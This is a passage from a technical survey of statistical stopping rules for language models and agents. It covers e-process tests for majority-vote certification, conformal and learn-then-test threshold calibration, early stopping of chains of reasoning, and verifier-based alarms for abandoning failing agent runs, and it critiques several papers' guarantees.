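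An evaluator who compares agents at several deadlines again faces the problem of repeated looks at the data, along with that of many comparisons. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* uses e-processes to compare policies for answering a question, such as giving one answer immediately or sampling several. The method replays recorded runs and credits a policy for an answer only if it is correct and arrives before the deadline.

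Only discordant prompts, where one policy succeeds and the other fails, provide evidence about which policy is better. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to win a discordant prompt, so a fair bet on the winner can at most double the gambler's wealth. Three discordant prompts can therefore raise it from 1 to at most 8, and reaching the threshold of 20 takes at least five wins in a row.

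In Gao's tests with Qwen2.5 models on four sets of tasks, the leading policy changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the wealth threshold of 20. The highest wealth was 3.675, from three discordant prompts out of 120. Presumably all three favoured the same policy, which would appear on a leaderboard as a lead of 2.5 percentage points. Four policies form six pairs, which makes 72 comparisons across the four sets of tasks and three deadlines. Bounding the chance of any false claim among them requires a threshold of 72 × 20, or 1,440, which takes at least eleven straight wins to reach. The 120 prompts were too few to tell whether the policies are equally good.

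*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates one model's average error rate on a large pool of questions while grading as few answers as possible. A smaller model first predicts the error on every question. The evaluator then grades answers one at a time, favouring questions where the prediction is likely to be wrong. The difference between the actual and predicted error is used to correct the estimate, with a weight inversely proportional to the chance of picking that question. If the evaluator was twice as likely to pick a question as under uniform sampling, its correction counts half as much, so favouring certain questions doesn't bias the evidence at each step.

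CELEUS produces a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it graded a median of 3,242 answers from a pool of 115,700 to reach a width of 5 percentage points, while a standard e-process with uniform sampling needed 8,144. Across three benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers. In a simulation with a permitted error rate of 5%, its interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, compared with 16.1% for Cer-Eval, an earlier method that lets the results influence how it groups the questions. The guarantee covers only the interval. The single estimate reported with it may be biased because the evaluator uses the data to decide when to stop.

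This approach is hard to apply to agents because agent benchmarks are small. Zhou and colleagues widen the interval to generalise from the pool to all questions of the same kind, and smaller pools need more widening. With their settings, this adds less than half a percentage point to each side for MMLU but about 16 points for a benchmark of 81 tasks, even if the evaluator grades all of them. An interval 5 points wide would require a pool of more than 3,500 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also treat the model's error on each question as fixed, whereas an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

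*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* presents SERPANT, a method for ranking models by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. It runs an e-process for each pair of models and limits the chance of making any false ranking claim, no matter when the evaluator looks at the results. It chooses the next comparison as in a tournament, so most of the human effort goes to models that are hard to tell apart. People may prefer a wrong answer that reads well, and the top-ranked model can still be unreliable.

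CELEUS and SERPANT both certify statements about a model's average behaviour. Suppose CELEUS puts a model's error rate between 8% and 13%. A user who stops that model halfway through a hard question can't apply this range to the current answer, because the range is an average over easy and hard questions and covers only finished answers. Even an evaluation of interrupted runs would give the same figure for every run stopped at the same point, so the system needs evidence from the run itself to tell a good run from a bad one.

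## Stopping when repeated answers agree

A system without access to the right answer can query the model again and check whether the answer changes. Self-consistency voting, introduced in 2022, samples several responses to the same prompt, ignores their reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Each vote is a complete attempt at the question, unlike in step-level voting, which applies the same idea to single moves.

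Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer will almost always win a large vote. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 responses raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

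The system also has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice answers. Two programs that do the same thing rarely match word for word, so a developer would have to compare their outputs on the same inputs.

### The first rules for stopping a vote

Making forty calls per question is wasteful if the first ten answers agree. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, first assumes that every possible distribution of answers is equally likely. It then estimates the probability that the leading answer so far is the model's most common answer, and stops when this probability passes a threshold (*Strategic Self-Consistency*, 2026). Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) stops when the answers within a short window agree closely enough.

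*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules save samples but have no proven limit on their error rate. For example, if a model gives two answers with probabilities 51% and 49%, stopping once one answer leads by three votes, which worked for the Towers of Hanoi, selects the less common answer 47% of the time.

A company that sells a model can also abuse a stopping rule if it runs the rule itself. *Strategic Self-Consistency* shows that a dishonest provider can generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one appear necessary under the rule.

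### Testing an answer chosen in advance

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that bounds the error at every stopping time. The system fixes a target answer before the vote, for instance by making one separate call to the model. The null hypothesis is that some other answer is at least as probable as the target. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the system certifies the target as the model's single most probable answer.

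The main part of the test is a betting game between the target and a rival answer. With a bet size of 0.5, each vote for the target multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, each vote for the rival multiplies it by 0.5, and other answers leave it unchanged. In general, m votes for the target and n for the rival give a wealth of

(1 + λ)ᵐ(1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ is the bet size. If the target is no more probable than the rival, the wealth never grows in expectation, so Ville's inequality applies. At 12 votes to 1, the wealth is 1.5¹² × 0.5, or about 65. This is enough, because the threshold for a 5% error level is 60. (It would be 20, but CITE divides the 5% equally among three possible kinds of failure.)

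Each rival has its own game, but the system only needs to check the game against the current runner-up. The runner-up has the most votes of any rival, so its game has the lowest wealth. If that wealth has reached 60, so has the wealth in every other game, including any game against a rival that is at least as probable as the target.

Unlike a rule with a fixed lead, this test requires a larger lead as opposing votes accumulate. With the same bet size, the target needs 14 votes against 2 opposing votes, but 28 against 10. A bet of 0.5 is best when the target is three times as probable as the runner-up. This ratio isn't known beforehand, so CITE spreads the initial wealth over several bet sizes, which usually requires a few extra votes.

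The pairwise test has a gap at the start. If every vote so far is for the target, there is no runner-up, and CITE treats the pairwise condition as met. On its own, this would certify the target after a single vote. CITE therefore has two more components:

- a lower bound on the target's probability, from a game that bets on whether each new answer will be the target;
- an upper bound on the probability of any one answer that has not yet appeared.

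To stop, the system also needs the target's lower bound to be above the upper bound for unseen answers. An answer with probability u stays unseen for t votes with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. CITE's upper bound is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most 1/60. Dividing by u allows for the many rare answers that might exist. The upper bound is 98% after one vote, so the system has to continue, and about 33% after 13 votes. If the target has 12 of those 13 votes, a suitable bet puts its lower bound just above 50%, so it passes all the conditions.

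Once a second answer has appeared, the two extra conditions add nothing to the error guarantee. An unseen rival has no votes, so the wealth in the game against it is at least as high as in the game against the runner-up. A simpler rule could treat a missing runner-up as one with zero votes and use the whole 5% for the pairwise test. With a bet of 0.5 and a threshold of 20, this rule would certify a target after eight straight votes.

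### Near-ties and small budgets

The number of votes depends mostly on the gap between the target and the runner-up. Each estimate is ln 60 divided by the growth rate of the wealth under the best bet size.

| Probability of target | Probability of runner-up | Approximate votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 45% | 35% | 650 |
| 42.5% | 37.5% | 2,600 |

Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the expected number of votes. Ota and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, this number is at most proportional to one over the squared gap plus one over the target's probability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. They also prove that no test with the same guarantee can use substantially fewer votes in the worst case, unless the target's probability is very small.

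Ota and colleagues tested CITE with two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), olympiad-level science problems (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and emergency-room decisions (ER-REASON). They made the runner-up answer the target to check for false certificates. With the permitted rate of false certificates set at 5%, the highest rate for any method they compared was 5.2%, with gpt-oss-20b on the emergency-room task, which is within chance variation of the limit. The rate was at most 1.2% for all other pairs of model and benchmark.

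When the target was the most common answer, CITE certified at least 98% of the emergency-room cases for Qwen3-30B after an average of about 12 votes. The science problems were harder, and gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 distinct answers to each. With up to 1,024 votes on these problems, CITE certified about twice as many answers as the Martingale Majority Certificate, a 2025 method that requires the leading answer to outweigh all the others combined.

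Many developers can't afford hundreds of calls per question. The BARS rule limits the number of responses and can return no answer if no option has a clear enough lead by then. The version with a proven guarantee can't certify any answer within the 16 responses per question that Liu, Li and colleagues used, so they ran a version with empirically chosen settings and no guarantee. On GSM8K, it used 22.3% fewer responses than a vote with eight responses for every question, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered.

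### A separate game for each answer

CITE's guarantee doesn't cover a system that chooses its target answer after seeing which one is ahead. Singh and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid this restriction by starting a new e-process for each answer when it first appears. Their method tracks the evidence for each answer separately, so the lead can change any number of times.

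Their method, e-RWSC, tests whether an answer has a probability above 50%, which is a stricter requirement than being the most common answer. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time can be much more common than any other and still not qualify.

The number of answers that will appear is unknown, so the method can't divide the error budget equally. It gives the jth new answer a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many answers appear. With a total budget of 10%, the first answer gets 5% and needs a wealth of 20, the second gets 1.7% and needs 60, and the third needs 120. By the union bound, the probability of ever certifying an answer without a majority is at most 10%.

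A reward model, which scores the quality of each response, helps set the size of the bets. Bad scores can slow certification but can't invalidate the bound, because the system places each bet before it sees the next answer. In the main experiments, an agreeing answer could multiply the wealth by at most 1.8. Seven identical answers in a row are enough for certification, since the first only starts the game and the other six raise the wealth to 34.

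Singh and Ray Chowdhury compared the method with CITE on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. When a method reached the maximum number of responses without a certificate, it returned an uncertified answer.

| Maximum responses | Method | Accuracy on all questions | Average responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | e-RWSC | 74.4% | 15.6 |
| 24 | CITE | 75.4% | 21.7 |
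| 512 | e-RWSC | 78.0% | 196.1 |
| 512 | CITE | 77.4% | 124.9 |

So e-RWSC used fewer responses but was slightly less accurate with the small budget, while it used more responses and was slightly more accurate with the large one. With the large budget, it certified answers to 65.2% of the questions. The remaining questions used all 512 responses each and contributed about 178 of the average of 196 responses per question. Singh and Ray Chowdhury also tried a heuristic version with no error guarantee, which reached 76.4% accuracy with an average of 18 responses.

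At the large budget, 94.5% of the answers that e-RWSC certified were correct, compared with 83.7% of those that CITE certified. But CITE certified answers to 85.8% of the questions, including many on which no answer had a clear majority. If CITE certified every answer that e-RWSC did, only about half of its additional answers were correct.

### Fresh calls and remembered attempts

These guarantees assume that the votes are independent draws from one distribution. This is plausible for fresh calls with the same prompt and settings, because no call has a record of the others. Even if the model strongly favours one answer, getting that answer in one call doesn't change its probability in the next.

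Some systems save computation by sampling one plan and completing it many times. Suppose 40% of plans lead to answer A in nine completions out of ten, and the other plans lead to A in one out of ten and to B otherwise. Calls that each sample a new plan give A 42% of the time, so B is more common overall. But if the system draws a plan of the first kind, nearly all the completions agree on A, and the test will certify A as the most common answer. This happens about 40% of the time, even when the test's nominal error level is 5%.

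*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that the certificate remains valid for the plan the system drew, but not for the model's behaviour across plans. More completions of the same plan don't solve this. In the example, the average of any number of these completions estimates A's overall share no more precisely than 1.6 fresh calls would.

A similar mistake is to treat a certificate for one question as evidence about the model's agreement on questions in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly on AIME problems. For each problem, they chose a leading answer from some of the responses and tested it on the others. The test certified a majority on 24% of the problems, although the leading answers averaged about 42% of the votes. A test that treated each problem as a single observation did not certify that the average share was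 above half.

Independence is much less plausible within a single run where the agent remembers its earlier attempts. If an agent repeats its previous answer 95% of the time, ten matching answers are little better evidence than one. An e-process doesn't solve this. Once the target has appeared, the next answer will probably be the target too, so the bets are no longer fair and the gambler's wealth grows even if fresh runs rarely produce the target. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe leave this kind of dependence as an open problem.

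To collect independent votes, a developer has to start separate runs, each with an empty memory and its own copy of the files. If one run takes an hour, 20 votes take 20 hours of computation.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. With the wrong answer as the target, CITE's pairwise test needs about 21 fresh calls on average to reach its threshold. The certificate is accurate even though the answer is wrong, because it certifies only that this is the model's most common answer.

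More votes then lower accuracy, as they do in step-level voting, and a majority vote of nine is right only about 2% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that accuracy rises monotonically with the number of responses, but this is false for questions where a wrong answer is the most common one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which more votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones.

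*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) reports results from nine responses to each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of problems, respectively.

The e-RWSC results show the same gap. At the 10% level, Singh and Ray Chowdhury found that every certified answer had a majority among the 512 responses, yet 5.5% of the certified answers were wrong. The permitted error level doesn't limit the share of certified answers that are wrong, which could be much higher for another model or set of questions. A developer needs questions with known answers to estimate that share.

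## Stopping thresholds set from past examples

A developer can set a stopping threshold by running the agent on questions with known answers, working out how often it would have erred under each candidate threshold, and picking one that would have kept errors rare. Each complete run, including its stopping rule, counts as a single data point in the resulting guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds however the steps within a run depend on one another, as long as past runs resemble the next one.

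### One score for each run

Reasoning models sometimes keep reasoning about a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) stop such runs by looking for phrases like "impossible to determine" in the reasoning. Every 250 tokens, a program divides the number of these phrases by the number of tokens so far and ends the run if this density exceeds a threshold. A false alarm means stopping on a question that the model could have answered.

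A run may go through 20 checks, so a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate at each check could stop more than 5% of runs by mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore record the highest density that each past run reached across its checks, which gives one number per run.

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from the ranking of past scores. ("Split" means that the calibration examples are separate from the data used to build the score.) Suppose there are 99 past runs on answerable questions. The developer sorts the highest density from each run and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the new run is exchangeable with the past ones, its highest density is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. The rule stops the run only if this happens, so the probability that any check raises a false alarm is also at most 5%.

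In general, with n past runs and a permitted rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With fewer than 19 past runs and α = 5%, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold gives the guarantee and the rule never stops a run.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. If the runs are independent, about one in ten calibration sets of 99 runs produces a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 8%. A developer who will use a single threshold for months may want more assurance.

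### Learn then test

The "learn then test" method limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate is too high. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents it as a form of multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate is above the permitted level. The developer uses only thresholds for which a test on the past runs rejects this hypothesis.

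Suppose an agent stops once its confidence in an answer passes a threshold, and the developer wants at most 10% of runs to stop early with a wrong answer. The developer chooses five candidate thresholds in advance and applies each to the same 200 independent past runs.

| Confidence threshold | Wrong early answers in 200 runs | Probability of so few if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | below 0.01% |
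| 0.95 | 7 | 0.05% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 14 | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 19 | 47% |

All five thresholds have a measured error rate below 10%, so ordinary tuning would choose 0.70, which saves the most computation. But 19 errors in 200 runs could easily occur even if the true rate were slightly above 10%. To limit the chance of accepting any bad threshold to 5%, the developer can allow each of the five tests a 1% chance of passing a bad threshold. The first three thresholds pass, and 0.90 saves the most computation among them. With probability at least 95% over the choice of past runs, its true error rate is at most 10%.

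### Deadlines that were not in the calibration

An e-process gives a bound that holds at every stopping time, provided that its bet at each step is fair given what came before. Whole-run calibration avoids assumptions about individual steps, but the resulting bound covers only the stopping policy that the developer calibrated.

Suppose a user interrupts the agent in the example after 3,000 tokens, when its confidence is 0.60, and takes the current answer. The 10% bound doesn't apply, because it was calculated from how often answers were wrong at the moment confidence passed 0.90. Answers at lower confidence could be wrong much more often.

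The effect of a deadline depends on which error the bound limits. Cutting a run short cannot increase the false-alarm rate of Xie and colleagues' rule, because a shorter run has fewer checks. Raising the token limit above the one used in the past runs adds checks, so the bound may no longer hold. The rule does not limit how often a forced answer is wrong in either case.

If the deadline is known, the developer can apply it to every calibration run. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does this with a method called Tail-CRC. The model works under a hard budget, and the system uses the answer's token probabilities to decide whether to submit it. Calibration limits the probability of submitting a wrong answer under that budget, again averaged over calibration sets. If deadlines vary, the calibration runs need deadlines that vary in the same way, including any tendency for hard tasks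 to get less time.

### Stopping an agent that searches in turns

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to agents that gather information over several turns in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*. Their method, MiCP, decides after each turn whether to stop. When it stops, it returns a set of candidate answers. They test it on adaptive retrieval, where the model searches for documents until it has enough evidence to answer, and on a ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches.

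At each turn, the model samples 15 answers, and MiCP groups those with the same meaning. If most of the samples fall into one group, the run can stop. The final set contains every group from the turns so far whose share of the samples passes another threshold. If the run reaches the last turn without stopping early, MiCP also adds the label "Can't Answer" to the set. (A separate threshold, also set from past questions, filters out irrelevant documents.)

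The coverage claim is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the correct answer if any turn's samples include it, and contains "Can't Answer" otherwise. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the set contains the correct answer with probability 1 − α. A model that never samples a correct answer could satisfy the claim by always running to the last turn.

MiCP gives each turn t its own error budget αₜ. This is the permitted share of stops among the open questions whose correct answer has not yet appeared. The budgets must satisfy

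Σ(1 − cₜ)αₜ ≤ (1 − c)α,

where cₜ is the fraction of open questions that are answerable at turn t, and c is the fraction of all questions whose correct answer appears at some turn. Suppose c is 60% and α is 10%. Then at most 4% of questions may stop before the correct answer has appeared. If the threshold for the final set drops the correct answer in at most 10% of the cases where it has appeared, this adds at most 6%, for a total of 10%.

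The published proof doesn't add up the errors in this way. It treats questions whose correct answer appears at some turn separately from the rest, and omits runs that stop at the first turn when the correct answer would have appeared at the second. The main text and the proof also define "answerable" differently when they set the last threshold. The main text counts only answers sampled before the stop, and with that definition the sum of 4% and 6% would cover the missing case.

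A more serious problem is that MiCP calculates its stopping thresholds from entropy, which is low when the samples agree, but compares them with the share of samples in the largest group, which is high when they agree. Suppose the budget αₜ for a turn is 5%, and 5% of the open questions whose correct answer has not yet appeared have an entropy below 0.3. Stopping when the entropy is below 0.3 would use exactly that turn's budget. Stopping when the largest group has a share of at least 0.3 would end the run whenever at least five of the 15 samples agreed, which might happen on most questions. If the code uses entropy in both places, only the description is wrong, but the guarantee still doesn't follow from the procedure as published.

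MiCP also sets several thresholds in sequence on the same calibration questions. The first threshold is fitted to these questions and determines which of them remain open at the second turn, so the remaining questions are no longer exactly exchangeable with new ones. A developer could avoid this problem by setting all the thresholds on one set of questions and counting the finished policy's misses on another. With ten misses in 200 fresh questions, the developer could claim a miss rate below 10% with 99% confidence.

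In tests with three models on five question sets, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases. The table shows part of the results, averaged over permitted error rates from 5% to 25%. Without early stopping, every run took three turns.

| Model and task | Average turns | Answers in the set | Answers in the set without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
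| Qwen3.5-9B, HotpotQA with ReAct | 2.52 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA with ReAct | 2.59 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 3.00 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 | 42.0 |

The savings were large on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates, and modest or absent elsewhere. The sets are often too large to use. A set with 43 entries on MuSiQue contains nearly everything the model sampled, because three turns produce only 45 samples. GPT-4o-mini's sets on TriviaQA were more usable, with about two entries each.

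### Stopping a single chain of reasoning

A system can also monitor one chain of reasoning and stop it partway. *Thought Calibration* (2025) and *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) set the stopping threshold from past examples, as Xie and colleagues do. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses an e-process instead of past examples.

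| Method | Signal | Hypothesis that leads to stopping if rejected | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thought Calibration* | a probe's prediction that the answer will not change | none within a run; past runs test whether a threshold's risk is too high | the threshold's risk on new questions |
| Wang and colleagues | confidence or entropy of a forced answer, a trained probe, or tokens used | none within a run; past runs show whether a threshold's risk is low enough | rate of wrong early answers, and a separate loss for giving up |
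| Xie and colleagues | density of phrases that express uncertainty | the question is answerable and similar to past ones | probability of ever stopping on such a question |
| Lee and colleagues | how long the forced answer has stayed the same | the signal does not tend to rise above its recent trend | probability of ever accepting an answer early if this is true |

*Thought Calibration* trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model's current answer matches the one it would give at the end of its full reasoning. The paper then chooses the stopping threshold with the Learn then Test method. A model can settle on a wrong answer early and keep it to the end, so a correct prediction from the probe does not show that the answer is right.

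Wang and colleagues instead compare the forced answer with the known correct one. Their system accepts an answer when confidence passes an upper threshold and gives up when confidence falls below a lower one, which rises as the run uses more tokens. The lower threshold saves computation on questions the model can't solve, where confidence might never reach the upper threshold.

The loss for giving up is the average accuracy of the current and later answers in the run. Suppose a run of ten chunks would give the correct answer only in the last one. If the system gives up at the first chunk, the loss is 1/10, even though the full run would have been correct. A system could give up on every such run at the first chunk and still meet a limit of 10% on the average loss.

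To allow for chance in the calibration set, Wang and colleagues add a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

to the measured risk, where δ is the permitted chance of choosing a bad threshold. With their 50 calibration examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 17 percentage points, so even a threshold with no errors on those examples couldn't meet a target of 10%. An exact binomial test would give an upper limit of 5.8% for zero errors in 50. The margin also applies to a single fixed candidate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searching over many candidates calls for a larger one, which they didn't use.

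The guarantee also assumes that risk changes in only one direction as the threshold rises, but a higher threshold makes the model reason for longer, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In 40 random splits of a set of competition mathematics problems, the measured risk stayed below the target with the margin but often exceeded it without the margin. Adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy when at least half of the questions were unsolvable, but saved few tokens when three quarters were solvable.

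Xie and colleagues calibrated their rule on grade-school problems and tested 12 models on four sets of mathematics questions. The rule stopped between 49% and 75% of runs on unanswerable questions and saved between 41% and 70% of the tokens on them. It also stopped between 2.6% and 5.5% of runs on answerable questions, so abstaining after each stop would lower accuracy on those questions by at most 5.5 percentage points. Three of the four sets differed from the calibration questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these rates. False alarms rose to 17% and 20% on two of those sets when the same procedure used the confidence of a forced answer as its signal.

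### An e-process for a stable answer

Calibrated thresholds may not work for a new model or task, and Lee and colleagues try to avoid this problem with an e-process. After each chunk of reasoning, their system forces an answer and counts how many times in a row it has been the same, up to eight. Dividing by eight gives a stability signal between 0 and 1, which the system smooths. Let sₜ be the smoothed signal and eₜ its slower-moving average. The wealth of the gambler who bets on accepting the answer is multiplied at each chunk by

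1 + λₜ(sₜ − eₜ),

where the bet λₜ depends only on earlier chunks and is at most 1/2. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of sₜ − eₜ, given the past, is never above zero. If this is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever accepting an answer early to α. A second e-process gives up on the run when stability keeps falling.

This null hypothesis does not refer to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer after every chunk. The stability signal rises from 1/8 towards 1 and stays above its slow average. With the published settings and an average that starts at the signal's first value, the wealth passes 10 at the fifteenth chunk, and the system accepts the answer at α = 10%. A model that gave the right answer every time would produce the same signal. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct in both cases, because the signal did rise.

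The null hypothesis is also likely to be false in ordinary runs, because the signal rises whenever an answer settles. Lee and colleagues therefore prove a weaker bound of αc, where c is a limit on the expected final wealth and would be 1 under the null hypothesis. Their estimates of c ranged from 158 to 1,118 across 12 combinations of model and question set, so the weaker bound is above 100% even with α = 1%.

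They acknowledge that α doesn't limit the rate of wrong answers. At α = 10%, the system accepted a wrong answer early in 36% of the runs that would have ended correctly at the full budget. At α = 1%, it did so in 19% of them. Lowering α therefore reduces errors, but its value doesn't indicate how many will remain.

The method nevertheless performed well in a comparison with Conformal Thinking at equal token use. The figures below are averages over the 12 combinations, and those for Conformal Thinking use the best of three signals at each budget. Full runs were 72.6% accurate.

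| Tokens used, at most | Conformal Thinking, may give up | E-process, may give up | Conformal Thinking, may only accept early | E-process, may only accept early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of a full run | 30.2% | 33.7% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 44.1% | 57.4% | 54.5% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 69.0% |

Most of the advantage disappears when the systems can't give up. Conformal Thinking again had only 50 calibration examples, and its wide margin may explain part of the remaining gap. Halving token use reduced accuracy by at least 15 percentage points for both methods. These token counts include the forced answers, which would add between 45% and 85% to the tokens used in a complete run.

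### Enough information for a wrong answer

*Valid Stopping for LLM Generation via Empirical Dynamic Formal Lift* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) uses another signal that doesn't depend on the correct answer. It compares the full model with a weakened version, for example one without the documents returned by a search. Each token's "lift" is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the full model to its probability under the weakened one, with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. An e-process accumulates evidence from the lift, and generation stops when this evidence passes a threshold.

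Akter and colleagues say explicitly that the result certifies sufficient information relative to the weakened model, not factual correctness. If a retrieved document contains a wrong date, the full model might give that date a probability of 0.8 and the weakened one 0.1. The lift is ln 8, or about 2.1, the same as for a correct date with the same probabilities.

Even the claim about information is doubtful as stated. Under the theorem, for every positive ε, the system has probability at most δ of stopping while the total lift minus its expected value is below ε. If ε is larger than this difference can ever be, every stop meets the condition, so the system should stop with probability at most δ, but it stopped regularly in the experiments.

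The method used 22% to 28% fewer tokens than other sequential methods on six benchmarks and added 12% computational overhead. Between 13.2% and 22.7% of the outputs it stopped were wrong. Akter and colleagues then added a correctness gate, which delays the stop until the sentence ends and the output passes a simple check, such as checking arithmetic with a calculator or comparing the output with the retrieved documents. With the gate, 10.9% were still wrong. The tests used GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, so the error rate may differ for current models.

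A developer can still use these signals with a correctness guarantee by choosing the threshold with learn then test. The developer counts the wrong early answers that each candidate threshold produces on past questions and accepts only thresholds with few enough errors. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for applications with a strict error limit, although it makes their method depend on past examples, which the method was meant to avoid.

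## Abandoning a run that looks likely to fail

An agent that has misread its task may keep working until its budget runs out, and the user pays for every step. A monitor can end such runs early, but it will also end some that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* turns the scores of any verifier into an alarm and lets the developer set a limit on the share of successful runs the alarm stops.

### From verifier scores to an alarm

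After each action, a verifier scores the run so far. In several of Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which read the question and the list of tool calls and wrote down a probability that the run would succeed.

Stopping a run whenever this probability drops below 1% can eliminate many runs that would have succeeded, even when the verifier's probabilities are exactly right. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with 100,000 runs, of which 99,000 have a 0.5% probability of success and 1,000 have a 50% probability. Without the rule, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed. The rule stops every run in the first group, and so loses about half of the 995 successes.

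E-valuator instead compares how probable the scores are in failing runs and in successful ones. The developer collects past runs with known outcomes and trains a simple classifier for each step. The classifier estimates the probability f of success from all the scores up to that step. If a share π of past runs succeeded, Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio of failure to success as

M = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

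For example, if 60% of past runs succeeded and f is 30%, then M is 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5. Scores like these are 3.5 times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one. In the example with 100,000 runs, the ratio for a score of 0.5% is only 2, because nearly all failing runs and half of the successful ones have that score.

The monitor recalculates M after each action and raises an alarm when M passes a threshold.

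### The exact ratio and the estimated one

The exact ratio is an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Suppose a low score has a 60% chance at each step of a failing run and a 20% chance at each step of a successful one, whatever the earlier scores were. A low score then multiplies the ratio by 3, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In a successful run, the expected multiplier is

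0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

as in a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a ratio of 1/α would stop at most a share α of successful runs.

In practice, the developer can only estimate the ratio. If the past successful runs happened to contain few low scores, the developer might estimate the 20% chance of a low score as 15%. The multipliers would then be 4 and 0.47, with an expected value of 1.18 in a successful run. Over ten steps, the expected ratio would grow to about 5, so the ratio would not be an e-process, and the threshold of 1/α would no longer limit false alarms to α. E-valuator also trains a separate classifier for each step, so the ratios at successive steps may not match the wealth in any single game.

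Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold with whole-run calibration. They take past runs that were not used to train the classifiers, find the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and set the threshold from these values. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α′ of new successful runs will ever exceed this threshold. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the ratio is, even if random numbers replace it, but the alarm would then catch few failures.

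### The number of successful runs required

By default, e-valuator splits a target false-alarm rate α into α′ = 0.9α and δ = 0.1α. A 10% target gives α′ = 9% and δ = 1%.

The safest threshold that the data can supply is the highest of the n recorded maxima. This threshold is too low only if all n runs stayed below the level that 9% of successful runs exceed, which has a probability of at most 0.91ⁿ. For this to be 1% or less, the developer needs

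n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.91 ≈ 48.8,

or 49 successful runs. All 49 must be in the part of the calibration set that determines the threshold. By default, that is half of the set, and the classifiers use the other half.

| Target false-alarm rate | Successful runs needed for the threshold | Total runs needed if half of all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | about 200 |
| 5% | 116 | about 460 |
| 1% | 765 | about 3,100 |

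Below the minimum, the software package from Sadhuka and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity and issues a warning. The monitor then never stops a run. (The paper's appendix derives this minimum correctly, but then advises users to choose settings for which n is below it, presumably by mistake.)

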